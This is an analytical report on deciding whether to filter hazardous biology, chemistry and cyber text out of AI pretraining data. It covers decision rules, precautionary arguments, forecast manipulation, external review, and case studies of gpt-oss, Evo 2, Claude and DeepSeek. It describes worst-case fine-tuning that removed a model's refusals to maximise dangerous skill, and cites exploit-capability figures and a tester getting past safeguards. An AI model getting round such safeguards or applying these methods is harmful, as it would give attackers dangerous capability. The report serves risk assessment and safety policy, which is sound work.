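Glarou and Jaggi point out that the data a developer removes need not be the data it uses to suppress a subject during training. With their method, a developer could, for example, remove a small set of documents and suppress a wider subject. The drawback is that a wider suppression set would include more harmless text. They have not tested this combination on hazardous subjects.

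### Paying to postpone the decision

The detachable modules of Roland and colleagues let a developer base the decision rule on a test of the finished model instead of a forecast, but they add overhead to every run.

Default filtering with the broad filter costs the example company 3% of the model's value, including 0.5% to build and run the filter. A developer with detachable modules pays a similar 0.5% to label the data, but it loses the other 2.5% only if the model crosses. At a base rate of 30%, it avoids that loss in 70% of runs, which saves 1.75% on average. If detaching the modules works as well as filtering, the method is worthwhile as long as its overhead beyond labeling is below 1.75%.

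The earlier estimate of the overhead, 1.2%, is within that limit. But when the researchers varied the number of separate story topics from 4 to 20, general performance was lower, at about 0.88 of an ordinary run's. That would put the overhead at 12% of training computation, or 2.4% of the model's value, making default filtering cheaper. The method also becomes less attractive as the base rate rises, because a developer that expects nearly every model to cross would detach the modules nearly every time.

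### Which input changes the answer most

Since p* is a ratio, doubling C has the same effect as halving e or L, so the input that matters most is the one that could be wrong by the largest factor. The table starts from the broad filter on the first closed model, where p* is 43%, and changes one input at a time across the ranges estimated earlier.

| Input | Value that favours filtering | p* | Value that opposes filtering | p* |
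|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.3% (few life science users) | 19% | 9% (many life science users) | Over 100% |
| e | 0.6 | 36% | 0.1 | Over 100% |
| L | 104% (attack ten times as likely) | 6% | 5% (attack a tenth as likely) | Over 100% |

L has the widest range, about twentyfold, because nobody knows the chance of an attack to within a factor of ten. C and e each vary by a factor of six or seven. Publishing the weights lowers p* from 43% to 5%, even though it also makes the filter less effective. That is a larger change than the uncertainty about L causes in the table's favourable case.

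The value of p* also depends on whose losses count. When C counts losses to the world instead of the company, it can fall to about 2%, which lowers p* to 29%, almost the same as the 28% that the middle forecast in the earlier example gives for p. If a company instead left out the harm to the public and counted only its own and its users' losses, L would be about 4% and p* would be 150%, so the company would never filter.

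The forecast matters only when p* lies within its range of uncertainty. The three forecasters in the earlier example put p at 14%, 28% and 53%. For the first closed model, with a p* of 43%, only the highest estimate would justify the broad filter, so a better forecast could be very useful. For the first open-weight model, with a p* of 5%, all three estimates justify filtering. A better estimate of the chance of an attack would help its developer more, because p* rises to 50% if that chance is a tenth of the assumed 1 in 1,000.

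Average losses may also be the wrong guide when the possible loss is as large as an epidemic. Richardson notes that most people are probably averse to risk and would act at a lower probability than C/L. A developer can find out how much lower by asking its board to choose between a certain loss, such as the $15 million cost of the broad filter, and different probabilities of the larger loss the filter would avert. The probability at which the board has no preference is its p*. However, the board can only answer for the risks its company is prepared to take, and most of the people who would bear L are not on the board.

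## Deciding when the forecast cannot be trusted

The decision rule compares p with the critical probability p*, so a developer needs a fairly precise p to use it. Many developers will have only widely varying estimates, such as the 14%, 28% and 53% that three competent forecasters could give for the same run. Others will have a single figure from colleagues who want the run to go ahead without a filter.

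### Rules that need no single probability

A developer that knows nothing about p can still compare the worst outcomes. Without a filter, the worst outcome is a crossing that costs L. With a filter, it is a crossing that costs C + (1 − e)L. The filter gives the better worst case when

C + (1 − e)L < L

which simplifies to C < eL. The developer therefore filters whenever the filter would be worth its cost in a certain crossing, which amounts to setting p at 100%.

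Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describes this as the maximin rule and contrasts it with minimax regret. Under minimax regret, the developer picks the action whose largest shortfall from the best possible result is smallest. If it filters a run that would have stayed below the threshold, it regrets C. If it leaves a run unfiltered and the model crosses, it pays L when it could have paid C + (1 − e)L, so it regrets eL − C. Filtering has the smaller maximum regret when

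C < eL − C

or C < eL/2. That amounts to setting p at 50%.

The developer usually knows something about p, for instance that it lies between a low estimate p₁ and a high estimate p₂. If it guards against the worst value in that range, it filters when p₂ exceeds p*. If it minimises regret, it compares the most it could lose on average by filtering, C − p₁eL, with the most it could lose on average by not filtering, p₂eL − C, and so filters when the midpoint of the range exceeds p*. If it uses the Hurwicz criterion, it picks a point in the range according to how cautious it wants to be, and filters when that point exceeds p*.

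*General Cautions about Precaution* (2021) counts all these rules as expressions of precaution, though it counts the Hurwicz criterion only in certain settings. It also describes a dispute about whether precautionary rules are coherent. Peterson argued that they conflict with attractive principles of rational choice, and Boyer-Kassem replied that this result depends on overly restrictive assumptions.

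The table applies the rules to the example company's broad filter, first with p unknown and then with a range of 14% to 53%.

| Model that would cross | p* | Worst case, p unknown | Regret, p unknown | Top of the range (53%) | Midpoint (33.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, first | 43% | Filter | Filter | Filter | Don't filter |
| Closed, tenth | Over 100% | Don't filter | Don't filter | Don't filter | Don't filter |
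| Open-weight, first | 5% | Filter | Filter | Filter | Filter |
| Open-weight, tenth | 50% | Filter | Tie | Filter | Don't filter |

A developer can know whether to filter the training data for the first open-weight model and the tenth closed one even if it doesn't trust its forecast at all. The choice between filtering by default and filtering only when a forecast calls for it matters for the other two models.

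Minimax regret can also give a different answer when the developer adds an option. For the first closed model, the costs with the narrow filter included are:

| | Would cross | Would stay below | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 14% | 0 | 4% |
| Narrow filter | 12.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Broad filter | 10% | 3% | 3% |

If only the broad filter were available, a developer minimising regret would use it. If the narrow filter were also available, that developer would choose it instead, while a developer guarding against the worst case would still choose the broad one. Steel notes that advocates of the precautionary principle have proposed both rules as interpretations of it, although the two can conflict.

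The worst-case rule is hard to defend when the developer knows something about p. Taken literally, it would have a company filter a tiny model with almost no chance of crossing. Using the top of a range of estimates avoids this, but the forecaster with the highest estimate then decides for everyone. Steel discusses a proposal by Stephen Gardiner to restrict maximin to cases that meet four conditions: nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe, it costs very little, and every alternative risks catastrophe. Filtering fails the second condition because e is well below 1. Steel objects that cases meeting all four conditions are too easy to be a guide. If C is close to zero and e is 1, p* is also close to zero, and a developer using expected costs would filter anyway.

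### Precaution against the filter's own harms

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against serious harm before science has settled whether the harm will occur. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A developer that filters at a forecast 5% chance of crossing the threshold already meets this standard. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. For training runs, this would mean filtering by default unless the developer could show that the unfiltered model would stay below the threshold.

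Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong version of the principle as "literally paralyzing". Both regulation and inaction create risks, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every step. Filtering biology data might delay a medicine, and filtering cyber data might prevent a defender from finding a flaw before an attacker does. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people focus on the risks that come easily to mind, neglect probabilities, and feel losses more keenly than missed gains. For example, an epidemic is easier to picture than the unidentified patients whose drug arrived late.

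The objection applies to the worked example of C. The model's $500 million value covers the company and its users but leaves out patients who would benefit from the users' research, while L includes every death in an epidemic at $10 million. Since L includes harm to the public, C must too. If the broad filter delayed research enough to cause one death, C would rise from 3% to 5% of the model's value, and p* for the first closed model would rise from 43% to 71%. At ten deaths, C would be 23%, and p* would pass 100% for the closed model and reach 38% for the first open-weight one. Nobody has estimated how many deaths the delay would cause, and researchers who could switch to another model would lose little.

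Sunstein accepts that spending money to prevent a small chance of disaster can be sensible. His objection therefore applies to filtering by default without considering what the filter destroys, but not to a rule that weighs p, C, e and L.

Steel defends the precautionary principle against what he calls the dilemma objection, that weak versions are trivial and strong ones contradict themselves. Some defenders reply that the principle should apply only when the evidence of harm passes a minimum level, but Steel answers that the evidence for the precaution's own side effects may pass it too. He relies instead on proportionality, which has two parts, according to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Consistency requires that a version of the principle never recommend both for and against the same precaution, and efficiency requires that it favour less costly precautions.

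Suppose a developer adopts the rule "filter any run that could plausibly contribute to 100,000 deaths". A critic who says this rule also forbids filtering would have to argue that the filter itself could plausibly lead to 100,000 deaths. That is far-fetched for one company's model when unfiltered rivals are available, but less so if every developer removed biology from every model for a decade. Proportionality therefore supports a single company's filter more clearly than an industry-wide mandate. To be efficient, the company would offer vetted users a restored version, which cuts C from 3% to 1.75%, before accepting the full loss.

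This defence works only if the rule is limited to catastrophes. If the rule covered any plausible death, it would apply to both filtering and not filtering, and Sunstein's paralysis would return. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Steel leaves "catastrophic" and "irreversible" too vague to settle such cases. A developer can fix this by setting a numerical threshold in writing.

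The reviewer's other complaint is that Steel builds caution into the science, the decision rule and the choice of rule, and so counts the same harm two or three times. This could easily happen with filtering. If a forecaster doubles p to be safe, a manager uses the top of a range, which is twice its centre, and a board halves the trigger, they would together filter at an eighth of p*. For the first closed model, that is a true probability of about 5%, although nobody chose that figure. The caution belongs in one place, preferably in L or the trigger, where others can see it.

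### Filtering first to keep the choice open

Economists have another argument for early caution, which does not require the developer to focus on the worst case. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, developed it independently. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. The government could postpone the road and still build it later, but it could not undo the loss of the forests. If it expects to learn more about the forests' value, a simple comparison of expected benefits understates the value of sparing them for now. The extra value is called quasi-option value, and it exists only when uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn occur together (OECD, *Quasi-option value*).

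*Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) applies the argument to cases where the irreversible mistake is a failure to act. If a regulator controls pollution and later finds the lake was never in danger, it can allow the pollution again, but if it waits, the lake may be beyond recovery.

Filtering has a similar asymmetry. A developer can teach a filtered model the missing material later, but Rathi and Radford describe a capability as "extremely hard to remove" once a base model has it. The asymmetry is greatest for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

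Suppose the example company has no programme for vetting users. It trains with the broad filter and releases the filtered model on time. Meanwhile, it restores the missing knowledge in a private copy and tests it. If the copy is below the threshold, the company releases it to everyone after three months. Otherwise, the company keeps it private.

Restoration costs 0.3% of the model's value and recovers 70% of the life science losses, or about 1.6%. The three-month wait forfeits a quarter of that. A false alarm then costs about 2.1% instead of 3%, and a filtered run that would have crossed costs 3.3% plus the harm the filter fails to avert. For the first closed model, filtering is the better choice when

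2.14(1 − p) + 10.3p < 14p

or when p is above 37%, compared with 43% for a filter the company never revisits. For the first open-weight model, the critical probability falls from 5% to 3.6%. Keeping the choice open therefore helps the case for filtering, but only modestly. If restoration took ten months of the model's one-year life, it would not be worth doing. Holding back the whole release while it restored and tested would cost the company more than the filter does. Each month is worth 8.3% of the model's value, and users who had to make do with an older model would lose half of that, or about 4.2%.

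Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action can still be the right one. Irreversibility reduces the action's benefits, which the decision maker then weighs against the costs as usual.

The argument also depends on the developer being able to reverse a filter. But a filter that is hard for an attacker to undo, as intended, may also be hard for the developer to undo. Rathi and Radford measured how many tokens of medical text their largest filtered models needed to match the unfiltered model. Models trained with token removal needed nearly nine times as many as those trained with document filtering. A developer might therefore prefer document filtering if it expects to restore the knowledge, and token removal if it wants lasting protection. Larger models needed less of this training relative to their pretraining, so restoring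 the knowledge may become relatively easier with scale for both developers and attackers.

Developers are most likely to neglect the third ingredient, learning. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives whatever the decision maker does from information that only the risky action produces. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether a field is worth developing, which strengthens the case for some drilling. For a filtered run, some information arrives anyway, such as rivals' test results or new trials with novices. But the developer learns little about its own unfiltered model unless it trains a small one or restores a private copy, and if it filters every run and does neither, it will never use the choice it has kept open.

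### How a trigger fails without anyone noticing

A forecaster can halve p without writing anything false. In the worked forecast, leaving out a doubling in the efficiency of training methods lowered p from 28% to 14%. Requiring a score of 67% instead of 60% to count as a crossing has the same effect. Either change would stop a company with a p* of 25% from filtering.

Competition gives the company a reason to make such changes. If it expects rivals to release unfiltered models, it may lose biologists to them by filtering, and a low p avoids an argument about whether to filter. The safety staff who make the forecast may also shade p upward if they expect more blame for a miss than for a false alarm.

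One run cannot reveal either kind of shading, because each shifts the forecast by 0.3 in log-odds, half its typical error of 0.6. Without bias, the average error over 16 independent predictions would normally be within about 0.3 of zero, so a shift of that size would begin to show. But scores from a single run are not independent. A model that is stronger than expected will probably score above the forecast on every test, so dozens of scores from one run may provide only as much evidence as a few independent predictions.

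A company should also worry if a forecast's omissions all favour the same decision, because honest forecasters sometimes leave out factors that would have raised p and sometimes factors that would have lowered it. Other warning signs are forecasts that cluster just below the trigger and a p that falls after the team that sells the model has read the draft.

A company can also reword its threshold after the forecast, as Google DeepMind has done for weapons uplift. The company may have good scientific reasons, but an outsider will struggle to tell whether it made the change for those reasons or for convenience.

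Filtering only when a forecast calls for it also distorts the forecaster's record, even when everyone is honest. In the earlier example of 100 runs, the forecaster raised 38 alarms, and 24 of those runs would have crossed. The company filters all 38, so it never sees what the unfiltered models would have done. Among the other 62 runs, it sees six crossings that the forecaster missed. A forecaster that caught 80% of crossings therefore appears to have caught none. A sceptic could add that none of the 38 filtered runs produced a dangerous model, which would be true whether the filters had worked or had never been needed. Under default filtering, the company would have no unfiltered runs to check the forecasts against.

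### Recording the forecast and letting outsiders check it

The easiest remedy is for the company to write down the forecast before it freezes the corpus and give a copy to someone outside the company. The record should include p, the expected scores on named tests, the planned effective compute and the score that counts as crossing the threshold. It should also include the company's values for C, e and L, because a company can also avoid filtering by raising C or lowering L. The company can set these values between runs, when no launch depends on them. If it later rewords a threshold, it can report the result under both wordings. If no such record exists, an outsider judging the decision would do better to ignore the forecast and start from the share of comparable models that have crossed the threshold.

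OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) explains that testing only the released version would miss what an attacker could do by fine-tuning it. According to OpenAI, its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned version did not reach the High level.

METR reviewed the method before the release. OpenAI first gave it an early draft of the paper, a description of the fine-tuning data, and transcripts from another model, o4-mini, that had been through the same process. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth.

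The review improved the evidence. An older OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the fourth, ProtocolQA, mattered a lot in deciding whether a model counted as High. METR asked for extra checks on that test. OpenAI found that an earlier version had overstated models' performance, and reran all the models on a corrected version. It also added training data closer to the test, to give the fine-tuned model a fair chance of doing well.

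The remaining urgent recommendation was to have clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that weighs test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had registered internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them, the reasons for them or the procedure it had followed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI kept the same standard after it saw the results.

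Several other limits came from the terms of the review:

- OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days.
- METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.
- The threat model left out better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result.
- METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

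METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions. METR did make one material edit to its discussion of the criteria for High at OpenAI's request, removing a comparison between the published paper and an earlier, confidential draft.

METR suggests that a developer should ideally publish its thresholds and keep them fixed between releases. Because new tests do appear, it offers a compromise in which the developer updates the thresholds regularly and shows them to the public or outside reviewers before running any test that uses them. A review of a filtering forecast would need the same rule, but it would have to happen earlier than METR's work on gpt-oss, which concerned a release decision long after the filtering decision. Reviewers of a forecast would need the pilot results and the threshold scores while the developer could still change the corpus.

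### Small paired runs and audits of alarms

To test a forecast, a developer needs unfiltered models. It can train pairs of small models on the planned corpus, one with the filter and one without. If each run used 1% of the main run's computation, a pair would cost the example company $2 million, or 0.4% of the model's value. The developer could then compare the unfiltered model's scores with its forecast and measure how much harmless ability the filter removes.

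Small pairs of filtered and unfiltered models provide less evidence about the threshold itself. Rathi and Radford gave medical exams to models smaller than their 1.8-billion-parameter ones, but even the unfiltered models scored too low to show whether filtering had worked. Similarly, Fisher and Hanemann argue that the value of a small trial of any development depends on how much of the information it yields. A developer should therefore train pairs at several sizes and check whether the gap within each pair grows with size as predicted.

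A more direct check is to restore the filtered-out knowledge to a private copy of the full-size model and run the dangerous-capability tests on it. OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning is much the same procedure, so one experiment could show both how easily an attacker might undo the filter and how dangerous the result would be. The company could audit randomly chosen runs, so that nobody could steer the audits towards convenient cases.

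In the example of 100 runs, auditing ten of the 38 alarms at $1.5 million each would cost $15 million. About six of the ten would be genuine, so the true share of genuine alarms could be between 26% and 88%. Ten audits would therefore only roughly confirm that the alarms were worth heeding, and a single company is unlikely to complete that many even over several years.

An audit will also tend to understate how dangerous the unfiltered model would have been, because restoration recovers only part of what the filter removed. If the restored copy stays below the threshold, the developer has good evidence about that copy, which is the one it would release, but weaker evidence that the original alarm was false. The developer should lower its next forecast less than it would if an unfiltered model had stayed below the threshold.

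## Applying the rule to biology, chemistry and cyber

The example company's figures for C, e and L describe a biology filter. A developer that also worries about chemical weapons or hacking needs separate figures for each, because the text removed, customers lost and harms averted would differ. Hardly anyone has measured these inputs outside biology. The chemistry and cyber figures below are guesses, chosen to show which input determines the decision.

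### Biology: a literature that a filter can find

Specialist papers with a distinctive vocabulary contain most of the knowledge that separates a general biologist from someone who could rebuild a dangerous virus, so O'Brien and colleagues could filter that knowledge out with little loss in the model's scores on general benchmarks.

Filtering biology data mainly affects virologists and people in neighbouring fields, and a developer can serve them with a version of the model that has the filtered knowledge restored. L is large because a pathogen spreads by itself after the attack. For frontier companies, p is uncertain only at the higher biological threshold.

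*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology. The model answered written questions very well but still fell short of human experts at the practical skill of debugging laboratory protocols. If troubleshooting is what stops most novices, a filter prevents harm only to the extent that models learn troubleshooting from the papers it removes.

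### Chemistry: hazards mixed with industry and teaching

Hazardous chemistry is harder to separate from ordinary chemistry. Armies used chlorine and phosgene as weapons in the First World War, and manufacturers now use both to make plastics. Nerve agents belong to the same chemical family as many insecticides. The general rules for planning a synthesis apply to medicines and poisons alike, and a capable model could probably use them to fill some of the gaps that a narrow filter left.

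A broad chemistry filter would make a model less useful for teaching, manufacturing, agriculture and drug development. Masking individual tokens might reduce this loss, but Rathi and Radford tested it only on medical text.

Developers usually assess chemistry and biology together, which hides how little evidence there is on chemistry. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and OpenAI's High level each cover both fields. Chen and colleagues tested a single filter for all weapons of mass destruction. Wallace and colleagues included organic chemistry in their fine-tuning data, but all eight tests they used to compare the models, four of their own and four from the nonprofit SecureBio, concern biology.

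L is probably smaller for chemistry than for biology, because a chemical agent does not spread from one victim to the next. The Aum Shinrikyo cult had trained chemists and its own production plant, and its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. Suppose that a bad chemical attack would kill 1,000 people, a loss of $10 billion at $10 million a death, and that the first unprotected model would add 1 in 100 to the probability of such an attack. That probability increase is ten times the one assumed for biology, assuming that chemical attacks are easier.

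The expected loss for an open-weight model is then $100 million, or 20% of the value of the example company's model. A closed model's safeguards would prevent 95% of that loss, leaving 1% of the model's value. The cost of blocking legitimate chemists and doing extra classifier work might add only another 1%, because the company already pays for safeguards against biological misuse.

Let the broad filter cost 4% of the model's value and avert 30% of the loss on a closed model. A narrow filter would cover only known weapons agents and how to make them. Added to a biology filter that the company is building anyway, it might cost 0.2% and avert 15%. For an open-weight model, the same discount as before, for people who get a restored copy, cuts the narrow filter's e to 0.09, and the critical probability is

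0.2 / (0.09 × 20) = 11%

A company that built the same narrow filter as a separate project would also incur the fixed 0.5%, which would raise the critical probability to 39%. Chemistry data is therefore worth filtering mostly as an extension of a biology filter.

### Cyber: a skill close to ordinary programming

Fixing a memory error and exploiting it both require understanding how the program fails. A developer cannot remove that understanding from a corpus without removing much of what makes the model good at writing software. Filtering could still remove vulnerability reports, published attack code and hacking tutorials. In the nearest test, Roland and colleagues filtered cybersecurity papers, but they measured only how well models predict such papers.

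Anthropic has tried to limit cyber skill at a later stage of training. It experimented with reducing the cyber skill of Claude Opus 4.7, and it kept cyber tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic writes that it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks and attributes any cyber skill the model has to general improvement.

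That statement concerns the tasks used to train the model, not its pretraining text. The card's description of the corpus lists only general cleaning methods and mentions no hazardous subject. Opus 5 is therefore not a test of a data filter, but it does show how much cyber skill a model gains without deliberate training in it.

The table compares it with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time of the tests. All tests ran with safeguards off.

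| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

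In OSS-Fuzz, the model gets an up-to-date build of an open-source program and no hint about where a flaw might be. OSS-Fuzz covers about 830 targets from 228 projects. In the Firefox test, the model starts from crashes that an earlier Claude model found and tries to turn one into a working attack.

Opus 5 finds flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but turns far fewer of them into attacks. Its lack of training on cyber tasks may explain the gap, but so may other differences between the two models. Anthropic did not train a version of Opus 5 with cyber tasks for comparison.

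The change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is more informative for a developer considering a filter. Neither model practised cyber tasks, yet Opus 5 produced six times as many complete Firefox exploits. The improvement must have come largely from better general ability, and a corpus filter would leave most sources of that ability in place.

The gap also narrows in longer attacks. The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and found that they performed similarly to Mythos 5. Opus 5 completed one of the attacks from start to finish in 8 of 10 attempts. On a network with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, though no model has completed all 23. The simulations had no human defenders, so the results overstate what the model could do to a well-run company.

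For the example company, assume that software work accounts for 40% of the model's value and security work for another 2%. A broad cyber filter destroys 3% of the software value and three quarters of the security value, and the company loses 2% of its remaining software business. Building the filter adds 0.5%, so C is about 4%.

Cyber attacks kill fewer people than epidemics but happen far more often. The NotPetya malware did about $10 billion of damage in 2017, by the usual estimate. If the first unprotected model raised the chance of an attack that size by 10 percentage points, the expected loss would be $1 billion, the same as in the biology example. L can then stay at 14% of the model's value for a closed model and 200% for an open-weight one.

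The difference lies in e. Given the evidence from Opus 5, 0.05 is a reasonable guess for a closed model, which makes the critical probability 4 / (0.05 × 14), or 571%. Even if a crossing were certain, the filter would have to avert at least 29% of the loss to be worth using.

The developer of a closed model has better tools than filtering. Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours attacking Opus 5's safeguards and completed one of the sample tasks, with a method that Anthropic does not expect to work widely. Testers at 10a Labs completed none in 16 hours. Anthropic also lets verified defenders apply to have blocks removed, while a filter cannot make such exceptions. A developer can also leave out cyber tasks when it chooses practice tasks after pretraining. It has a model to test by then, so it does not need the kind of forecast that filtering requires.

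### Closed and open-weight releases

The next table compares the three domains for the first model to cross a threshold. L, like C, is a share of the model's value.

| Filter | C | e, closed | e, open-weight | L, closed | L, open-weight | p*, closed | p*, open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, broad | 3% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 14% | 200% | 43% | 5% |
| Chemistry, broad | 4% | 0.3 | 0.18 | 2% | 20% | Over 100% | Over 100% |
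| Chemistry, narrow, added to biology | 0.2% | 0.15 | 0.09 | 2% | 20% | 67% | 11% |
| Cyber, broad | 4% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 14% | 200% | Over 100% | 67% |

If a model is likely to cross in cyber, the developer should keep its weights private. The cyber filter is almost useless. It would leave 97% of a $1 billion loss in place, and the model is worth only $500 million. The last cell is misleading on its own because it makes the filter look worth using on an open-weight model, simply because L is so large. Biology has the same problem in a milder form, since the broad filter leaves a loss of $700 million.

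A developer can test the finished model and withhold the weights if it has crossed, and this changes the value of the filter as well. Suppose that worst-case tests catch 80% of crossings. When they do, the company runs the model as a closed service, which costs it the closed model's 14% and another 10% for the lost benefits of an open release. When they don't, it publishes a dangerous model and the loss is 200%. If the unfiltered model would have crossed, the broad biology filter then averts

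0.2 × (0.3 × 200) + 0.8 × (0.5 × 24) = 21.6%

of the model's value, and the critical probability is 3/21.6, or 14%, compared with 5% for a developer that publishes without testing. With tests that catch 95% of crossings, it is 21%. The same calculation for the cyber filter gives 185%, so a developer that tests properly has no use for it.

Tests do not replace the biology filter, because a developer that finds a crossing can no longer release the model openly, and a filter might have prevented that. Tests do make the forecast more useful. The lowest forecast in the earlier worked example (14%) called for a filter when the critical probability was 5%, but does not at 21%.

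Developers also have options that fall between a closed service and a download. Thinking Machines, which publishes open-weight models, lets customers fine-tune models on its own servers. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that this gives users most of the benefits of openness while the provider can still monitor them, keep its guardrails and revoke access. The company concedes that fine-tuning gives misusers more scope than ordinary access does. L for such a release therefore lies between the closed and open figures. A filter should also be harder to undo than on published weights, since the provider can inspect any dataset that a customer uploads to restore the missing knowledge.

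A developer that might publish a closed model's weights later should use the open-weight figures from the start, because the corpus will be the same.

### gpt-oss: a reused filter and a worst-case test

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company removed harmful text from the pretraining data, especially text about hazardous biology, using filters it had built for GPT-4o, a closed model. The company also cut several biology datasets by about half.

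Wallace and colleagues looked for an effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar scores on general tests. OpenAI had not halved the biology data for o4-mini. After the researchers trained away o4-mini's refusals too, the two models scored similarly in biology. The researchers concluded that the filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

This comparison measures the effect of the halving, not of the reused hazard filter, and the two models differ in other ways. The result is unsurprising, though, because large corpora repeat their main facts many times, so half the biology text still contains most of the biology. Even the much deeper cut in Marosi and Antal's Rust experiment left part of the skill in place. OpenAI's halving seems to have had almost no downside and almost no benefit, which means both C and e were close to zero.

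OpenAI could have measured e properly by training a second copy of its smaller model on unfiltered data. The larger model took 2.1 million hours to train on Nvidia H100 processors, and the smaller one took almost ten times fewer. At the $4 an hour that the protein researchers paid, the second copy would have cost about $1 million.

The company instead tested how dangerous the finished model could be. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, could collect biology data and had a computing budget of more than $1 million, but could not train such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without much loss of general ability. They also used reinforcement learning to raise the model's biological skill, training it to use a web browser and answer biology questions,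 some of which asked it to find errors that OpenAI's o3 had planted in protocols.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the resulting model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On SecureBio's four, it matched o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. In cybersecurity, the researchers trained it on hacking competitions, and it scored below o3 overall. OpenAI had classed o3 as below its High level, so it concluded that gpt-oss was too.

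The conclusion depends on OpenAI's disputable judgment that o3 had not crossed the biology threshold. On a stricter reading of the threshold, both o3 and gpt-oss would have crossed it. Wallace and colleagues also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most tests. They did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could be made, which would mean gpt-oss adds even less risk.

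OpenAI appears to filter by default. It applied the same hazard filter to a closed model and an open one, and it has not described any forecast that prompted the filtering. The decision rule supports that choice. If gpt-oss had reached High, it would have been among the first open-weight models to do so, and for such a model an existing narrow filter is worth using when the probability of reaching High is above about 2%. Two months before the release, OpenAI had warned that its upcoming models would reach High. The rule also supports a broader filter than OpenAI used if that probability is above about 6%, or somewhat higher because OpenAI tested before release.

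### Evo 2 and ESM3-open: filtering by database label

The developers of the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3-open also filtered by default. They removed viral sequences based on the type of sequence, without forecasting what a model trained on them could do. Forecasting would have been hard, since the usual thresholds are based on how much a model helps a novice, and these models do not converse.

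Filters for biological sequence data are the easiest to build because sequence databases record which organism each entry comes from. A developer can remove a family of viruses with a query instead of a classifier. C is then almost entirely the loss to researchers who study those viruses.

The protein-model study showed that anyone can cheaply restore the lost ability, so e is probably small. If only 5% of the harm would come from people who never get a restored copy, the critical probability is 10% or lower only when L is at least 200 times C. A ratio that high is plausible for a model that could help design a pandemic virus, but much less so for a small model. The case for filtering these models' training data by default therefore depends on filtering being cheap, and it would fail if virologists made up a large share of the users.

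### Thinking Machines and DeepSeek: deciding at release

Thinking Machines wrote its July 2026 post after releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It based the release on internal tests, tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study of worst-case ability, and concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. That is a judgment about L for a model that is not the first of its kind. The company made this judgment after training, so it follows neither filtering policy.

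The post treats filtering as a research question. Thinking Machines finds the early evidence, including work by O'Brien and colleagues, promising enough to pursue, but gives two reasons for doubt. The first, which concerns e, is that a capable model may work out what the filter removed. The second, which concerns C, is that the line between dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge may be too blurred for a filter to separate them. Both doubts are more serious for cyber than for biology. The company is hopeful only about filtering for dangerous abilities that "depend on specialized knowledge", which describes virology better than hacking.

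DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on December 3, 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes how the company will decide which models to release with open weights. DeepSeek compares each model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed ones, separately for cyber attacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

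| Tier | The model's ability in that domain | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above it, but below the leading closed models | Risk analysis, mitigations, tests without guardrails and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Risk analysis must show a documented safety margin |

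The tiers track the loss, L, though their names are easy to confuse with that symbol. A model in the lowest tier resembles the tenth open-weight model to cross, and one in the middle tier resembles the first. A model in the top tier may be the first of any kind to cross.

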